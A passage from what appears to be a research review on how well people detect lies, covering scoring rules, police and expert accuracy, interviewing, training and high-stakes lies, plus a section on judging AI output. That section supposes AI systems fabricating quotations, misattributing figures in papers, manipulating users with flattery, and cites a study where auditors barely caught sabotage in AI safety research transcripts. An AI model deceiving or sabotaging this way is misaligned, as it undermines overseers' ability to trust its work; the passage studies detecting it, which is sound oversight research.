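The logarithmic rule punishes confident mistakes far more severely, and it exposed overconfidence that accuracy doesn't measure. Judges who questioned a human consultant were right 74% of the time, but their average score was −1.24, worse than if they had answered "50%" at the start and stopped. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.2 of the lost points. A judge who always claimed 74% confidence, and was right that often, would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty. These judges scored lower because they were too sure of their wrong verdicts.

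Scoring rules work only if judges understand them. A judge who notices that certainty earns the maximum score when right may conclude that sounding certain is always the best strategy, and then the rule encourages the exaggeration it is meant to prevent. Michael and colleagues tried to avoid this by showing judges, before they committed to a verdict, the score they would get if they were right and if they were wrong.

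A scoring rule can also reward effort weakly. Suppose a study pays the quadratic score in dollars, and harder work would raise a judge's accuracy from 54% to 58%. If the judge reports confidence honestly, the expected payment rises from 75.2 to 75.6 cents, or about half a cent per case. A plain bonus of one dollar per correct verdict would pay four cents more for the same improvement. For a judge who is close to guessing, as most judges of lies are, a quadratic rule would need stakes about eight times as large to give the same incentive.

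## Are professional lie catchers better than lay people?

Police officers, judges and auditors deal with liars throughout their careers, but they are not good at spotting lies in the standard experiment, where they watch recordings of strangers. Bond and DePaulo found 20 comparisons in which experts and non-experts judged the same messages. On average the experts did slightly worse, by 0.025 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.08 either way. In a test with 16 messages, luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so even at the favourable end of the margin, the experts' advantage would be less than one point.

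Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reached the same conclusion from 108 studies with 16,537 people. Professionals averaged 55.5% accuracy and others 54.2%, and neither experience nor confidence was significantly related to accuracy. The two reviews appeared in the same year and presumably share many experiments, so they aren't independent confirmations.

Both reviews average results across very different jobs. Bond and DePaulo counted anyone whose background researchers had considered relevant, including job interviewers and criminals. Some specialists may do better than this mixed group. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* describes a review of research on children's lies, in which professionals such as social workers, police officers and teachers slightly outperformed lay people. But adults overall recognised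 only 47.5% of the children's lies.

### A greater readiness to accuse

Experts seem to be more suspicious. Across all the studies in Bond and DePaulo's review, they called 52.3% of messages honest, compared with 55.7% for non-experts. After adjustment for other differences between the studies, the averages imply that experts caught about 52% of lies, compared with about 47% for non-experts, but also wrongly accused about 44% of honest speakers, compared with about 41%. Sensitivity (d') was just under 0.2 for both groups, so the experts differed mostly in having a lower threshold for calling a message a lie.

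When both groups judged the same messages, the difference in suspicion was smaller and could have been due to chance. Some of the difference may depend on whom the experts were judging. Bond and DePaulo point out that student judges often watch fellow students, while professionals usually judge people unlike themselves and may be less inclined to give them the benefit of the doubt.

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier review by Meissner and Kassin, which found that people with experience in police or social work were biased towards seeing lies but no better at telling them from truths. That finding rests on only four comparisons, and other researchers have found no such bias. A bias towards seeing lies would fit with police investigators' tendency to believe false confessions, since disbelieving a denial and believing a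 confession both favour a finding of guilt.

### Why experience teaches so little

Professionals may have little to learn from experience. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Hartwig and Bond compared the behaviour that makes people suspicious with the behaviour that accompanies lying. The two matched fairly well, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 in separate analyses. People mostly suspect speakers who seem incompetent or ambivalent, and pay much less attention to eye contact than they claim. They fail mainly because even the right signs are only weakly connected with lying, so a detective who studies a stranger's face has hardly more to go on than a student does.

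Levine proposes in *Deception and Deception Detection* that accuracy is slightly above chance because a few people are terrible liars and the rest are quite good. If one liar in six were unmistakable and judges guessed about everyone else, they would be right about 54% of the time, which is the usual result. Under this explanation, professionals have no advantage because the only liars they can spot are the ones anyone can spot.

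Levine also notes that in everyday life most lies come to light later, through a confession or evidence that contradicts the story. Discussing their own results, Aamodt and Custer similarly note that people outside the laboratory look for stories that don't make sense, evasive answers and conflicts with earlier statements by the speaker or others. Judges in the standard experiment can't check a story, so professionals can't use any skill they have at finding evidence.

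### Luck and the "wizards"

A group's average can hide a few exceptional judges, but luck can also make ordinary judges look exceptional. If every judge had a true accuracy of 54%, about one in 14 would still get at least 12 out of 16 messages right. Bond and DePaulo (2008), in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, estimated that without this luck, judges' accuracy would have a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Judges differed more in how readily they believed people than in how accurate they were. O'Sullivan and, separately, Pigott and Wu criticised the analysis, and Bond and DePaulo published a reply.

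O'Sullivan and Ekman reported in 2004 that they had discovered 29 "wizards" of lie detection. The later criterion for an expert was a score of at least 80% on two of three tests, on which most people averaged about 50%. Bond and Uysal objected that chance could explain the wizards' results. If each test has ten items, someone who guesses has a 5.5% chance of scoring at least 80% on any one test, and a 0.9% chance of doing so on at least two of the three. About 43 of every 5,000 guessers would therefore be expected to qualify.

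O'Sullivan replied that Bond and Uysal had misrepresented how she selected her experts. Her stronger evidence is that none of the experts, who later numbered 50, was a college student, although the researchers had examined thousands of students. If the experts had scored well by luck, students should have done so as often as detectives. This argument depends on whether students who did well on one test had the same chance as detectives to take the others.

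Retesting people is a better way to separate skill from luck. Gary Bond (not the Bond of Bond and DePaulo) tried this in *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008), using videos of paroled felons. Among the students and law-enforcement staff who watched them, he identified two experts, both correctional officers, who scored above 80% in their first assessment. *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009) reports experiments in which students judged videos in two sessions a week apart. Their scores were highly consistent when children answered yes-or-no questions about something they had done wrong, but not when adults gave true or invented accounts. Even students with consistent scores had difficulty detecting lies.

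Some groups have done well in a single experiment. *A Few Can Catch a Liar* reports high accuracy for two law-enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists, who judged videos of people lying or telling the truth about their opinions. Bond and DePaulo are sceptical of such results because scores of around 70% tend to come from short tests and from only some of the people tested. Bond also alleged incompetence in one publication on accuracy and suppression of data in another. The researchers he accused replied in *Scoring and reporting* that he had distorted a manuscript they had tried to publish.

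A few people may well be unusually good at detecting lies. But an employer who used a short test to find them would mostly hire people who had scored well by luck, and two correctional officers are too small a sample to justify favoring their profession.

### Interviews about a quiz

Professionals have done far better when researchers let them ask questions. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*, asked an expert interrogator to find out which students had cheated in a quiz. Jarrett (2014) describes the procedure in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*. The 33 students took a difficult quiz with cash prizes, each with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. Four looked at the answer sheet while the experimenter was out of the room.

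The expert, who trained police and soldiers in interrogation, then talked to each student for about four minutes. The expert asked how the student had known the correct answers, how somebody might cheat, and what the partner would say when interviewed next. The expert also threatened an investigation if the student had cheated to sabotage the study, but suggested that cheating for money wouldn't be so bad.

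These questions probably work in different ways. An honest student can explain where an answer came from, while a cheat has to invent a source. Mentioning the partner warns a cheat that someone else may tell the truth. Contrasting sabotage with money gives a cheat a less serious offence to confess to. All four cheats confessed and nobody confessed falsely. The expert was right about all 33 students, though calling everyone honest would have been right about 29 of them.

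The second experiment provides better evidence because cases with and without cheating were more evenly split. Five American federal agents, each with their own style, interviewed 89 students for three to 18 minutes. In 40 cases, the student or their partner had cheated. The agents correctly judged whether cheating had occurred in 87 of the 89 cases, and who, if anyone, had cheated in 85.

Levine and colleagues then showed the tapes to other students, who could not ask questions. In the first experiment, 136 watchers were right 79.1% of the time. In the second, 34 watchers saw 36 randomly chosen interviews by the agents and were right 93.6% of the time, about four points less than the agents. Both scores are far above the usual 54%. Since the watchers had no special expertise, much of the agents' advantage must have come from asking questions that drew out answers almost anyone could interpret.

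Many of those answers were confessions, which the agents obtained in 34 of the 40 cases of cheating and, again, never from an innocent student. A judge who assumed that everyone who confessed had cheated and everyone else had not would have been right in 83 of the 89 interviews, or 93%. The agents were right in only four more. The watchers' 93.6% is about what this rule would give on tapes that included the confessions.

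Only six interviews in the second experiment therefore tested whether the agents could recognise cheating that nobody admitted. The agents made only two mistakes altogether, so they must have recognised at least four of the six. This is encouraging, but six cases are far too few to estimate an accuracy rate.

Getting a confession is still a valuable skill, provided that innocent people don't confess too. None of the 78 interviews without cheating produced a false confession, but with so few interviews the true rate could be almost 4%. The rate could also be higher in a long police interrogation than in a short conversation about a quiz.

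The two experiments tested just six experts and one kind of misconduct, which the suspects knew about and could easily admit. Levine and colleagues also didn't have lay people conduct interviews with the same questions. An inexperienced interviewer with a good list of questions might have done nearly as well, in which case the skill would be fairly easy to teach.

Asking questions does not automatically help judges detect lies. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which questioning people makes them more believable but does not make judges more accurate. Players of RogueAI could ask their suspects whatever they liked and still did little better than guessing. Useful questions produce what researchers call diagnostic information, meaning answers that are likely to differ depending on whether the person is lying.

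Interviewers can get such answers by holding back evidence. Suppose an entry log shows that a suspect was in the office on Sunday. Mentioning the log at once gives a guilty suspect time to invent an innocent reason for being there. If the interviewer first asks about the weekend, the guilty suspect may deny being there, while an innocent one has less reason to hide it. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) summarises a review by Levine, in which expert questioning was up to 77% accurate and withholding evidence raised accuracy to 85%.

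The evidence is therefore stronger for skill at obtaining diagnostic information than for skill at reading behaviour, even though much of the evidence for the former comes from a few experiments by the same researchers. Researchers have tested skill at reading behaviour hundreds of times, and neither professionals nor supposed wizards have done reliably well.

### Knowing why someone would lie

Judges who know enough about the situation may not need to question anyone. In *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013), 32 students described a high-school course they had liked or disliked. An instructor told each student that one description would let them leave immediately, while the other would mean watching a clock for another 15 minutes. All 32 gave the description that let them leave, which was a lie for half of them, so anyone who knew the instructions could work out who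 was lying.

Other students then judged the recordings. Some saw the instructions, some saw the speaker, and some saw a speaker's instructions followed by that speaker's description.

| What judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speaker, without sound | 51% |
| Speaker, with sound | 58% |
| Instructions only | 97% |
| Instructions, then speaker with sound | 99% |
| Instructions, then speaker without sound | 76% |

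A silent video of the speaker did not help judges by itself, and adding it to the instructions made them 21 points less accurate. The instructions were a nearly perfect clue, but with the video, judges partly relied on body language instead. They also became too suspicious, calling 29% of honest speakers liars.

Incentives are rarely this informative. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that not every incentive leads everyone to lie, and that judges often don't know a speaker's motives. They give the example of a murder defendant, who has a strong motive to deny the crime whether guilty or innocent, so knowing the motive reveals little about whether the denial is true. Incentives are useful only when they would lead honest and dishonest people to say different things, or when they make lying more likely in one case than in another.

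Judges also tend to neglect facts about the situation unless someone points them out. Bond and colleagues describe an experiment by Schul and others in which judges knew that no more than a third of the events were deceptive. They could have been right at least 67% of the time by calling everything truthful, but they scored below 60%. In experiments by Blair, Levine and Shaw, judges who were told what was normal in a situation benefited only after the researchers motivated them to do well and explained what the information meant. Motivation may matter more when judges have useful information, although the explanation could have caused most of the improvement.

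### What training changes

Hauch and colleagues combined 30 experiments that compared trained and untrained judges. Training improved accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations on average, or roughly four percentage points in a typical test of about 20 messages. The average was 0.37 in published studies and 0.20 in unpublished ones, so published studies alone would overstate the benefit. Most of the trainees were students, and only about a tenth of the studies trained police or parole officers.

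The content of the training made a considerable difference.

| Type of training | Studies | Improvement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on verdicts | 4 | 0.19 |
| Body language or voice | 10 | 0.28 |
| A combination of types | 9 | 0.34 |
| What the speaker says | 7 | 0.65 |

Training that focused on what people say taught judges to look for features that are somewhat more common in true accounts, such as plentiful detail, spontaneous corrections and admissions of forgetting. The improvement of 0.65 would be about seven percentage points in a 20-message test, which is useful but would still leave a typical judge wrong about four times in ten.

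Training can also change how readily judges call a statement a lie, instead of making them better at telling lies from truths. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, trained judges caught more lies but recognised hardly any more truths. Courses on the signs of truthfulness improved the recognition of truths by 0.78 standard deviations, while courses on the signs of lying did not improve it. All the courses on truthfulness focused on what people say, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from the focus on truth or the focus on words. Sessions of 20 minutes or less had no overall effect.

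Training in micro-expressions, very brief facial movements, has attracted much attention but has little support. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to receive this training, a bogus course or no training. The trained group did not outperform the others at detecting lies. Each person judged only five videos, so the experiment could have missed an improvement of several points, but not a dramatic one.

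Simpler advice may be more effective, because people find it hard to combine many weak clues into one verdict. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies of judges who relied on the most diagnostic clue and ignored the rest. This helped them distinguish lies from truths. The materials included handwritten statements, transcripts and live interviews.

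The courses that Hauch and colleagues reviewed mainly taught people to interpret finished statements, usually on video. A course in questioning would need a different test, in which trained and untrained interviewers question similar suspects and untrained judges watch the tapes. If the judges were more accurate with the trained interviewers' tapes, the course would have improved the evidence. If only the interviewers' own verdicts improved, they would have learned to interpret answers better but not to obtain more useful ones.

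## Which kinds of expertise help in judging AI output?

Three kinds of expertise can help people judge AI output: familiarity with AI systems and how they usually write, knowledge of the subject, and practice in checking work against sources and records. Each can expose a deception that the other two would miss. Years of interviewing suspects probably teach people little about checking a chatbot's report on bridge design.

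Suppose a website presents a chatbot's article about a flooded town as reporting, and the article quotes residents who don't exist. Someone who reads chatbot prose every day may notice that the residents all talk in the same polished sentences, though an engineer would find nothing wrong with the account of the flood and a fact-checker could hardly prove that the quotations were invented.

In a report defending a cheap bridge design, a chatbot might quote its sources correctly but confuse a material's stiffness with its strength. Checking the quotations would not reveal this error, but an engineer would recognize it and reject the report. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists assessed a model's answers to scholarly questions, and several found that it had conflated technical concepts.

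An AI agent might write a research paper that reports a method's accuracy as 84.2% when its log shows that the figure came from a different experiment. The prose and the science would both look normal, so only someone who opened the log would find the error. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), annotators looked for misattributed numbers in AI-written papers by tracing reported figures to the experiment files.

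Any of these could also be an honest error, and the same expertise would expose it. Studies of how people find errors in AI output are therefore useful here, even when nobody knows whether the model was trying to mislead.

### Editors who use chatbots

The most striking result on familiarity is about telling AI-written text from human-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine native English speakers through Upwork at $2 per text, or roughly $15 to $30 an hour. The judges read articles of under 1,000 words in batches of 60. Half came from American publications, and a language model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Judges had about a week for each batch and never learned which of their verdicts were right.

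The table gives the percentage of AI-written articles each judge correctly identified (hit rate) and the percentage of human-written articles each judge mislabelled as AI-written (false-alarm rate). The "disguised" articles came from a model told to avoid the clues the judges relied on.

| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
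| Frequent user 1 | 97 / 3 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 7 | 90 / 23 | 97 / 7 |
| Frequent user 2 | 97 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 87 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 87 / 10 | 88 / 12 |
| Frequent user 3 | 87 / 7 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 59 / 2 |
| Frequent user 4 | 90 / 7 | 97 / 13 | 100 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 6 |
| Frequent user 5 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 7 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 1 |
| Majority of these five | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 |
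| Four other judges, average | 57 / 52 | – | – | – | – | – |

The five frequent users regularly wrote or edited with chatbots. The other four did not. Their sensitivity (d') was only about 0.1, but they were nearly as confident as the frequent users (4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4).

The frequent users' scores on the first batch are inflated, because Russell and colleagues used that batch to select them. One of the five users came from the original sample. The researchers then tested ten more people with similar backgrounds and kept the four who did well on five difficult articles and got at least 90% of the whole batch right, so the right background clearly doesn't guarantee the skill. The later batches are a fairer test, and on those the five users still averaged a hit rate of about 86% and a false-alarm rate of about 6%, or a d' of about 2.6.

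Experience with chatbots or with text may not be enough on its own. One of the four weaker judges used chatbots every day, but not for writing. The other three did writing, editing or similar work but had seldom or never used a chatbot. Four people are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern is consistent with the skill coming from reading a lot of AI prose closely.

The frequent users mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They knew that these models overused words such as "testament" and "crucial", listed things in threes and ended on a vaguely optimistic note. The other judges suspected any fancy word or neutral tone, and they expected people to write more grammatically than chatbots, when the opposite was true. The frequent users' judgments, like the formula that picked out the liar in RogueAI, were based on enough examples to show which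 clues mattered.

Such knowledge can go out of date quickly. The third frequent user treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, but o1-pro used plenty of both. This judge caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles but none of the disguised o1-pro articles.

The majority vote of the five judges misclassified only one of the 300 articles. The judges apparently made their mistakes independently, since their individual scores would then lead to one or two majority errors. They also looked for different things. One noticed that AI-written articles kept quoting people called Emily or Sarah, while another concentrated on whether quotations sounded natural. Voting would help much less with human liars, because most judges misjudge the same people. Even if five judges made independent mistakes and were each right 54% of the time, their majority vote would be right only about 57%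 of the time.

### Knowing that an AI wrote it

Recognising AI authorship is a different skill from recognising deception. An article can be accurate or false whether a chatbot or a person wrote it, and Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy. People who oversee an AI system usually know that it wrote everything in front of them, so spotting a word like "testament" doesn't help them decide which parts to distrust.

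Frequent users have also had an unusually good chance to learn to recognize AI-written text, because they have read many texts that they knew came from a chatbot. But they seldom find out which of those texts misled them. They would probably learn to spot deception from this experience only if someone told them afterwards when it had occurred.

Regular chatbot users can recognise some kinds of manipulation when they look for them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 users two replies to the same message and asked whether either seemed manipulative or deceptive. One reply was neutral, and the other used a tactic such as flattery or unrequested product recommendations. Participants recognised the manipulation in 82.9% of cases, far more often than the shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' study noticed sponsored recommendations, but they had a neutral reply for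 comparison and were asked to look for manipulation. Participants' self-rated understanding of AI had no clear link with how often they recognised manipulation, and all of them were regular users, so the effect of familiarity remains uncertain.

The models that Russell and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones may be harder to recognise. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish news written by six language models from news written by people. Those who reported more expertise were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35), but participants gave only about two verdicts each.

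Fine-tuning, or further training on selected texts, may remove all the clues that a text was written by AI. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes a comparison of readers with and without training in writing. The trained readers preferred human writing to ordinary AI writing 82.7% of the time, 38.7 percentage points more often than the untrained readers. After the researchers fine-tuned the AI on particular authors' books, both groups preferred its writing and the gap shrank to 6.7 points. The comparison measured preference rather than detection, but the researchers suspect that fine-tuning had removed the clichés and awkward phrases that trained readers used to recognise AI writing.

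Subject knowledge helps less than familiarity with AI writing in judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones, a d' of about 0.5. Training may not help much either. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which training raised recognition of text by GPT-3, an early model, to only about 55%.

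Software can increasingly detect AI-written text for the judge. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. Even when the software is right about who wrote a text, the judge still has to work out whether the text is true.

### Specialists checking AI reports

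Knowing the subject should help more with that question, but specialists can still miss many errors. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked PhD students to check AI-written research reports on topics in which they had published. The students chose the reports they felt most confident about checking. They knew that the researchers had hidden test claims with known answers among the rest, but not which ones. They judged only 60.8% of these test claims correctly.

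This score is difficult to interpret because 120 of the 143 test claims were false. A specialist who caught 55% of the false claims and accepted 90% of the true ones would have a d' of 1.4 and score about 61%, but someone who rejected two thirds of the claims at random would get about the same score. The students could therefore have been fairly good judges who expected most claims to be true. That expectation would have been reasonable, since only 27% of the ordinary claims were unsupported.

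In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that checkers needed very specific knowledge. People who worked on one branch of language-model research were slower and made more mistakes when they checked a report about a neighbouring branch. Senior academics often paid less attention to details than PhD students. These informal observations suggest that "expert" is too broad a label for deciding who should check what.

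Professional qualifications don't prevent people from trusting a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed doctors made 736 decisions about dermatology questions with help from a model. The researchers did not warn them that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The help made the doctors more accurate overall but led them to rely on wrong answers.

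Comparisons between experts and lay people can be hard to interpret when the two groups rate different things. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five doctors and ten lay people assessed the same AI answers to medical questions. The doctors rated accuracy and possible harm, while the lay people rated trustworthiness, clarity and how easily they could act on the advice. The lay ratings were uniformly favourable, but this may only mean that the answers were easy to follow.

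*LongEval* (2023) compared MTurk workers with Upwork freelancers who had professional writing experience. Both groups looked for planted errors in summaries of long texts, and the freelancers were right 90% of the time, compared with 62% for the MTurk workers. The freelancers also agreed with one another much more, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.71 compared with 0.15. They were not specialists in the subject, so their advantage may have come from careful reading.

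### Who decides what is correct?

An answer key written by experts can hide the experts' own mistakes. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), the researchers acted as experts and checked AI-written story summaries that other annotators had already judged. They found 19 unfaithful summaries that the annotators had missed, but missed 11 that the annotators had caught. If the experts' verdicts had been the answer key, those 11 correct catches would have counted as false alarms.

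Experts may disagree with one another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts who rated a chatbot's emotional support agreed more on how soothing it was (kappa 0.80) than on endorsement (kappa 0.40). Nobody can score well against both experts when they disagree that much.

Researchers can reduce this problem by planting the errors themselves. Huang and colleagues altered sentences in genuine AI reports, using a catalogue of real model mistakes, and later asked the specialists to confirm that these alterations were errors. This gives a more dependable answer key, though a planted error may be easier or harder to find than one a model makes unprompted.

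### Practice in checking

Shenoy and colleagues found that experience in checking doesn't guarantee success. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), 25 auditors of varied experience had 90 minutes per case and distinguished corrupted from honest research little better than chance (AUROC 0.59).

The way people organise their checking may also matter. Huang and colleagues' specialists recorded their own verdicts on the test claims before seeing an AI fact-checker's verdicts and reasons. On their own, the specialists judged 61% of the claims correctly, compared with the AI's 73%. After comparing their reasons with the AI's, they reached 80%.

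The specialists were selective about when they followed the AI. They changed to the correct verdict 80% of the time when the AI was right and they had been wrong, and kept their correct verdict 83% of the time when the AI was wrong. Two further rounds with stronger AI checkers raised their accuracy to 90.9%, although some of this gain may have come from looking at the same claims again.

Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, by contrast, became more confident in an AI's wrong answers after researching them. They had read the AI's answer before doing any research, whereas Huang and colleagues' specialists had worked through the claims first. Either this earlier work or their knowledge of the subject may have made the specialists harder to mislead. The specialists also had two competing arguments to compare, like a judge who hears a debate. But when both they and the AI had been wrong, the specialists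 never reached the right verdict.

This kind of checking is slow. The project took more than 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds. In the pilot, people concentrated well on the first few claims and then became less careful. Part of a good checker's skill may therefore be choosing which claims to check while still alert.

### Separating expertise from pay and time

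Experts usually differ from other judges in more than knowledge. Huang and colleagues paid their specialists about $30 an hour, more than local research assistants earned, and made full payment depend on passing the hidden tests. If these specialists had outperformed online workers who spent two minutes on each claim for a flat fee, it would be unclear whether the cause was knowledge, pay or time.

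Where judges are recruited can matter more than whether they claim expertise. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested how well people could tell whether "they" referred to one person or several. Online workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, and other online workers 69.0%. Local students with expertise in English reached 80.8%. Comparing only the students with the non-expert workers would have suggested that expertise raises accuracy by almost 12 points, but the self-described experts online showed no such benefit.

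Russell and colleagues avoided part of this problem by offering everyone the same $2 per text. But most of the frequent users had passed a trial to get the job, and the five batches cost the researchers $865 per judge. If the applicants knew that doing well would bring more work, they had an extra reason to be careful.

To separate the effects of knowledge and pay, researchers could have specialists and lay people check the same AI reports under the same time limit. Within each group, they would randomly assign half the judges a flat fee and the other half a bonus for correct verdicts. The table shows invented d' values for three possible results.

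| What improves judgment | Lay, flat fee | Lay, bonus | Specialist, flat fee | Specialist, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alone | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pay alone | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Only the two together | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A study that compared lay people on a flat fee with specialists on a bonus would find 0.4 and 1.0 whether the difference came from knowledge alone, pay alone or the two together. But an employer should respond differently in each case. If knowledge alone helps, specialists don't need a bonus. If pay alone helps, the employer doesn't need to hire specialists. If judges need both, hiring specialists on a flat fee would achieve nothing. The last case is plausible, because Laux and colleagues' bonus for judging photographs had a clear effect only on people who also had detailed rules.

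Testing whether a bonus helps specialists more than lay people takes more judgments than testing whether it helps at all. In the table's last row, specialists' accuracy would rise from about 58% to 69% if half the reports were deceptive and the judges had neutral thresholds. Researchers would need about 600 independent judgments in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting that the bonus helped only specialists. For example, 25 people in each group could each check 24 reports, which would take 250 hours per group at 25 minutes a report. Detecting an extra gain of only four points for specialists would take about 4,900 judgments per group.

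This design still has a weakness, because researchers can't randomly assign doctorates as they can pay. Specialists may be more conscientious or better readers than lay people on the same fee. A dollar may also motivate a doctor less than it does an online worker, so the bonus should probably be a fixed share of each person's normal earnings. Familiarity with AI is easier to test. Researchers could randomly choose some people to spend several weeks editing a model's writing and tell them which passages were misleading. They could then compare this group with people paid the same to do other editing.

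## Do higher stakes make deception easier to detect?

A suspect lying about a murder has far more to lose than a student lying about a favourite film. Some investigators and psychologists therefore argue that the usual 54% accuracy reflects trivial lies, told by people who hardly cared whether anyone believed them. Their argument concerns the deceiver's stakes, but the judge's stakes could matter too, if people become better at spotting lies when a mistake would hurt them.

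### Why fear might give liars away

According to the leakage hypothesis, a liar with a lot to lose feels fear or guilt, which shows in the face or voice despite efforts to hide it. An honest speaker feels these emotions less, so an attentive judge can tell the two apart. Hartwig and Bond (2014) use this name for the argument in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* and trace it to Darwin, who thought that people find strong emotion hard to suppress.

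Trying hard to seem honest may also make liars easier to catch, which psychologists call the motivational impairment effect. Hartwig and Bond describe a 1983 experiment by DePaulo, Lanier and Davis in which judges caught motivated liars more easily than unmotivated ones when they had access to nonverbal behaviour, but less easily when they had only the words. Motivation apparently improved what the liars said but worsened their delivery.

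The argument is weakest in assuming that honest speakers feel less pressure than liars. An innocent suspect can also go to prison and may be just as frightened as a guilty one. Some research even suggests that pressure helps speakers. *Testing the motivation impairment effect during deceptive and truthful interaction* reports that motivation often improved both what people said and how they behaved, whether they were lying or telling the truth.

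### Police officers and real crimes

*Police Lie Detection Accuracy* (O'Sullivan, Frank and colleagues, 2009) provides the main evidence that higher stakes make deception easier to detect. It compared results for 31 groups of police officers from 23 studies in eight countries. Officers who judged high-stakes lies were significantly more accurate than those who judged low-stakes lies. A lie counted as high-stakes if it involved the liar personally or could bring the liar substantial rewards or punishments. This broad category included lies about strongly held opinions as well as lies about serious crimes, according to a passage quoted in a Humintell blog post with the same title as the paper.

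Five of the 23 studies used recordings of real police interviews with suspects. *High stakes lies* (Wright Whelan, Wagstaff and Wheatcroft, 2015) lists police officers' accuracy in these studies as between 64% and 72%. The recordings contained true and false statements by the same guilty people, so officers could not succeed just by recognising who looked like a criminal. Restrictions on the recordings prevented the researchers from showing them to lay people, so the officers may have done well because the lies were serious or because the officers were used to police interviews.

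*Detecting true lies*, by Mann, Vrij and Bull, is one of the five studies and gives some idea of how officers reached their verdicts. The more accurate of the 99 officers tended to mention signs of lying in the suspect's story. A story can have gaps and contradictions whether or not the person telling it is afraid, so this result doesn't particularly support the leakage hypothesis.

O'Sullivan and colleagues also compared separate studies, which differed in their speakers, recordings and officers as well as in the stakes. They left out at least one relevant experiment, in which Vrij and Mann showed police officers real appeals by people whose relatives were missing or dead. Some of the people making the appeals were responsible for the disappearance or death. *The truth about lies* (2010) reports that the officers did no better than chance. Including this experiment would have lowered the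 average for high-stakes lies.

Wright Whelan and colleagues found much higher accuracy with the same kind of material. They showed 36 public appeals to 70 police officers and 37 students. In half of the appeals, the speaker was lying and was later convicted of involvement in the crime. The police were right 72% of the time and the students 68%. If the judges had little bias toward either verdict, their overall accuracy of 71% corresponds to a sensitivity (d') of about 1.1, compared with about 0.2 in a typical experiment. The majority verdict was correct for 33 of the 36 appeals.

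It is unclear how much of this accuracy came from the stakes. Wright Whelan and colleagues included no low-stakes lies for comparison, and they suggest that judges may have recognised a "type" of person instead of signs of lying. Longer appeals were no easier to judge, which is consistent with judges relying on a quick overall impression. The researchers also told judges before each clip how the speaker was related to the victim, so judges could draw on what they knew about who tends to commit such crimes. The selection of appeals may also have raised accuracy, because killers whose lies were never discovered would not have been in the sample.

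The officers did better than the students only on the deceptive appeals, and officers with more years of service were no more accurate than those with fewer. *Lie Detection During High-Stakes Truths and Lies* (Carlucci, Compo and Zimmerman, 2013) also used real events. Students and police officers watched recordings of routine traffic stops, without the final search that showed whether the driver had something to hide. Students were right 63% of the time and police officers 60%, which was not a reliable difference.

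### Signs of lying in 144 groups of speakers

Hartwig and Bond tested the leakage hypothesis more directly by asking whether serious lies contain better evidence of deception. They combined results from 144 groups of speakers, who produced 26,866 messages. For each group, researchers had recorded at least two possible signs of lying, such as details in the story or an impression of nervousness, and used a formula to predict from these signs who was lying. Hartwig and Bond compared how well the predictions matched the truth, using a correlation in which 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

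| Speaker's motivation | Groups | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the researcher's instructions | 86 | 0.54 |
| Moderate | 41 | 0.48 |
| High | 16 | 0.55 |

The highly motivated speakers had all lied outside the laboratory, mostly to cover up a crime, but their lies were no easier to detect than lies told at a researcher's request. Strong emotion made no significant difference, and neither did whether the person spoke alone, in an interview or in conversation.

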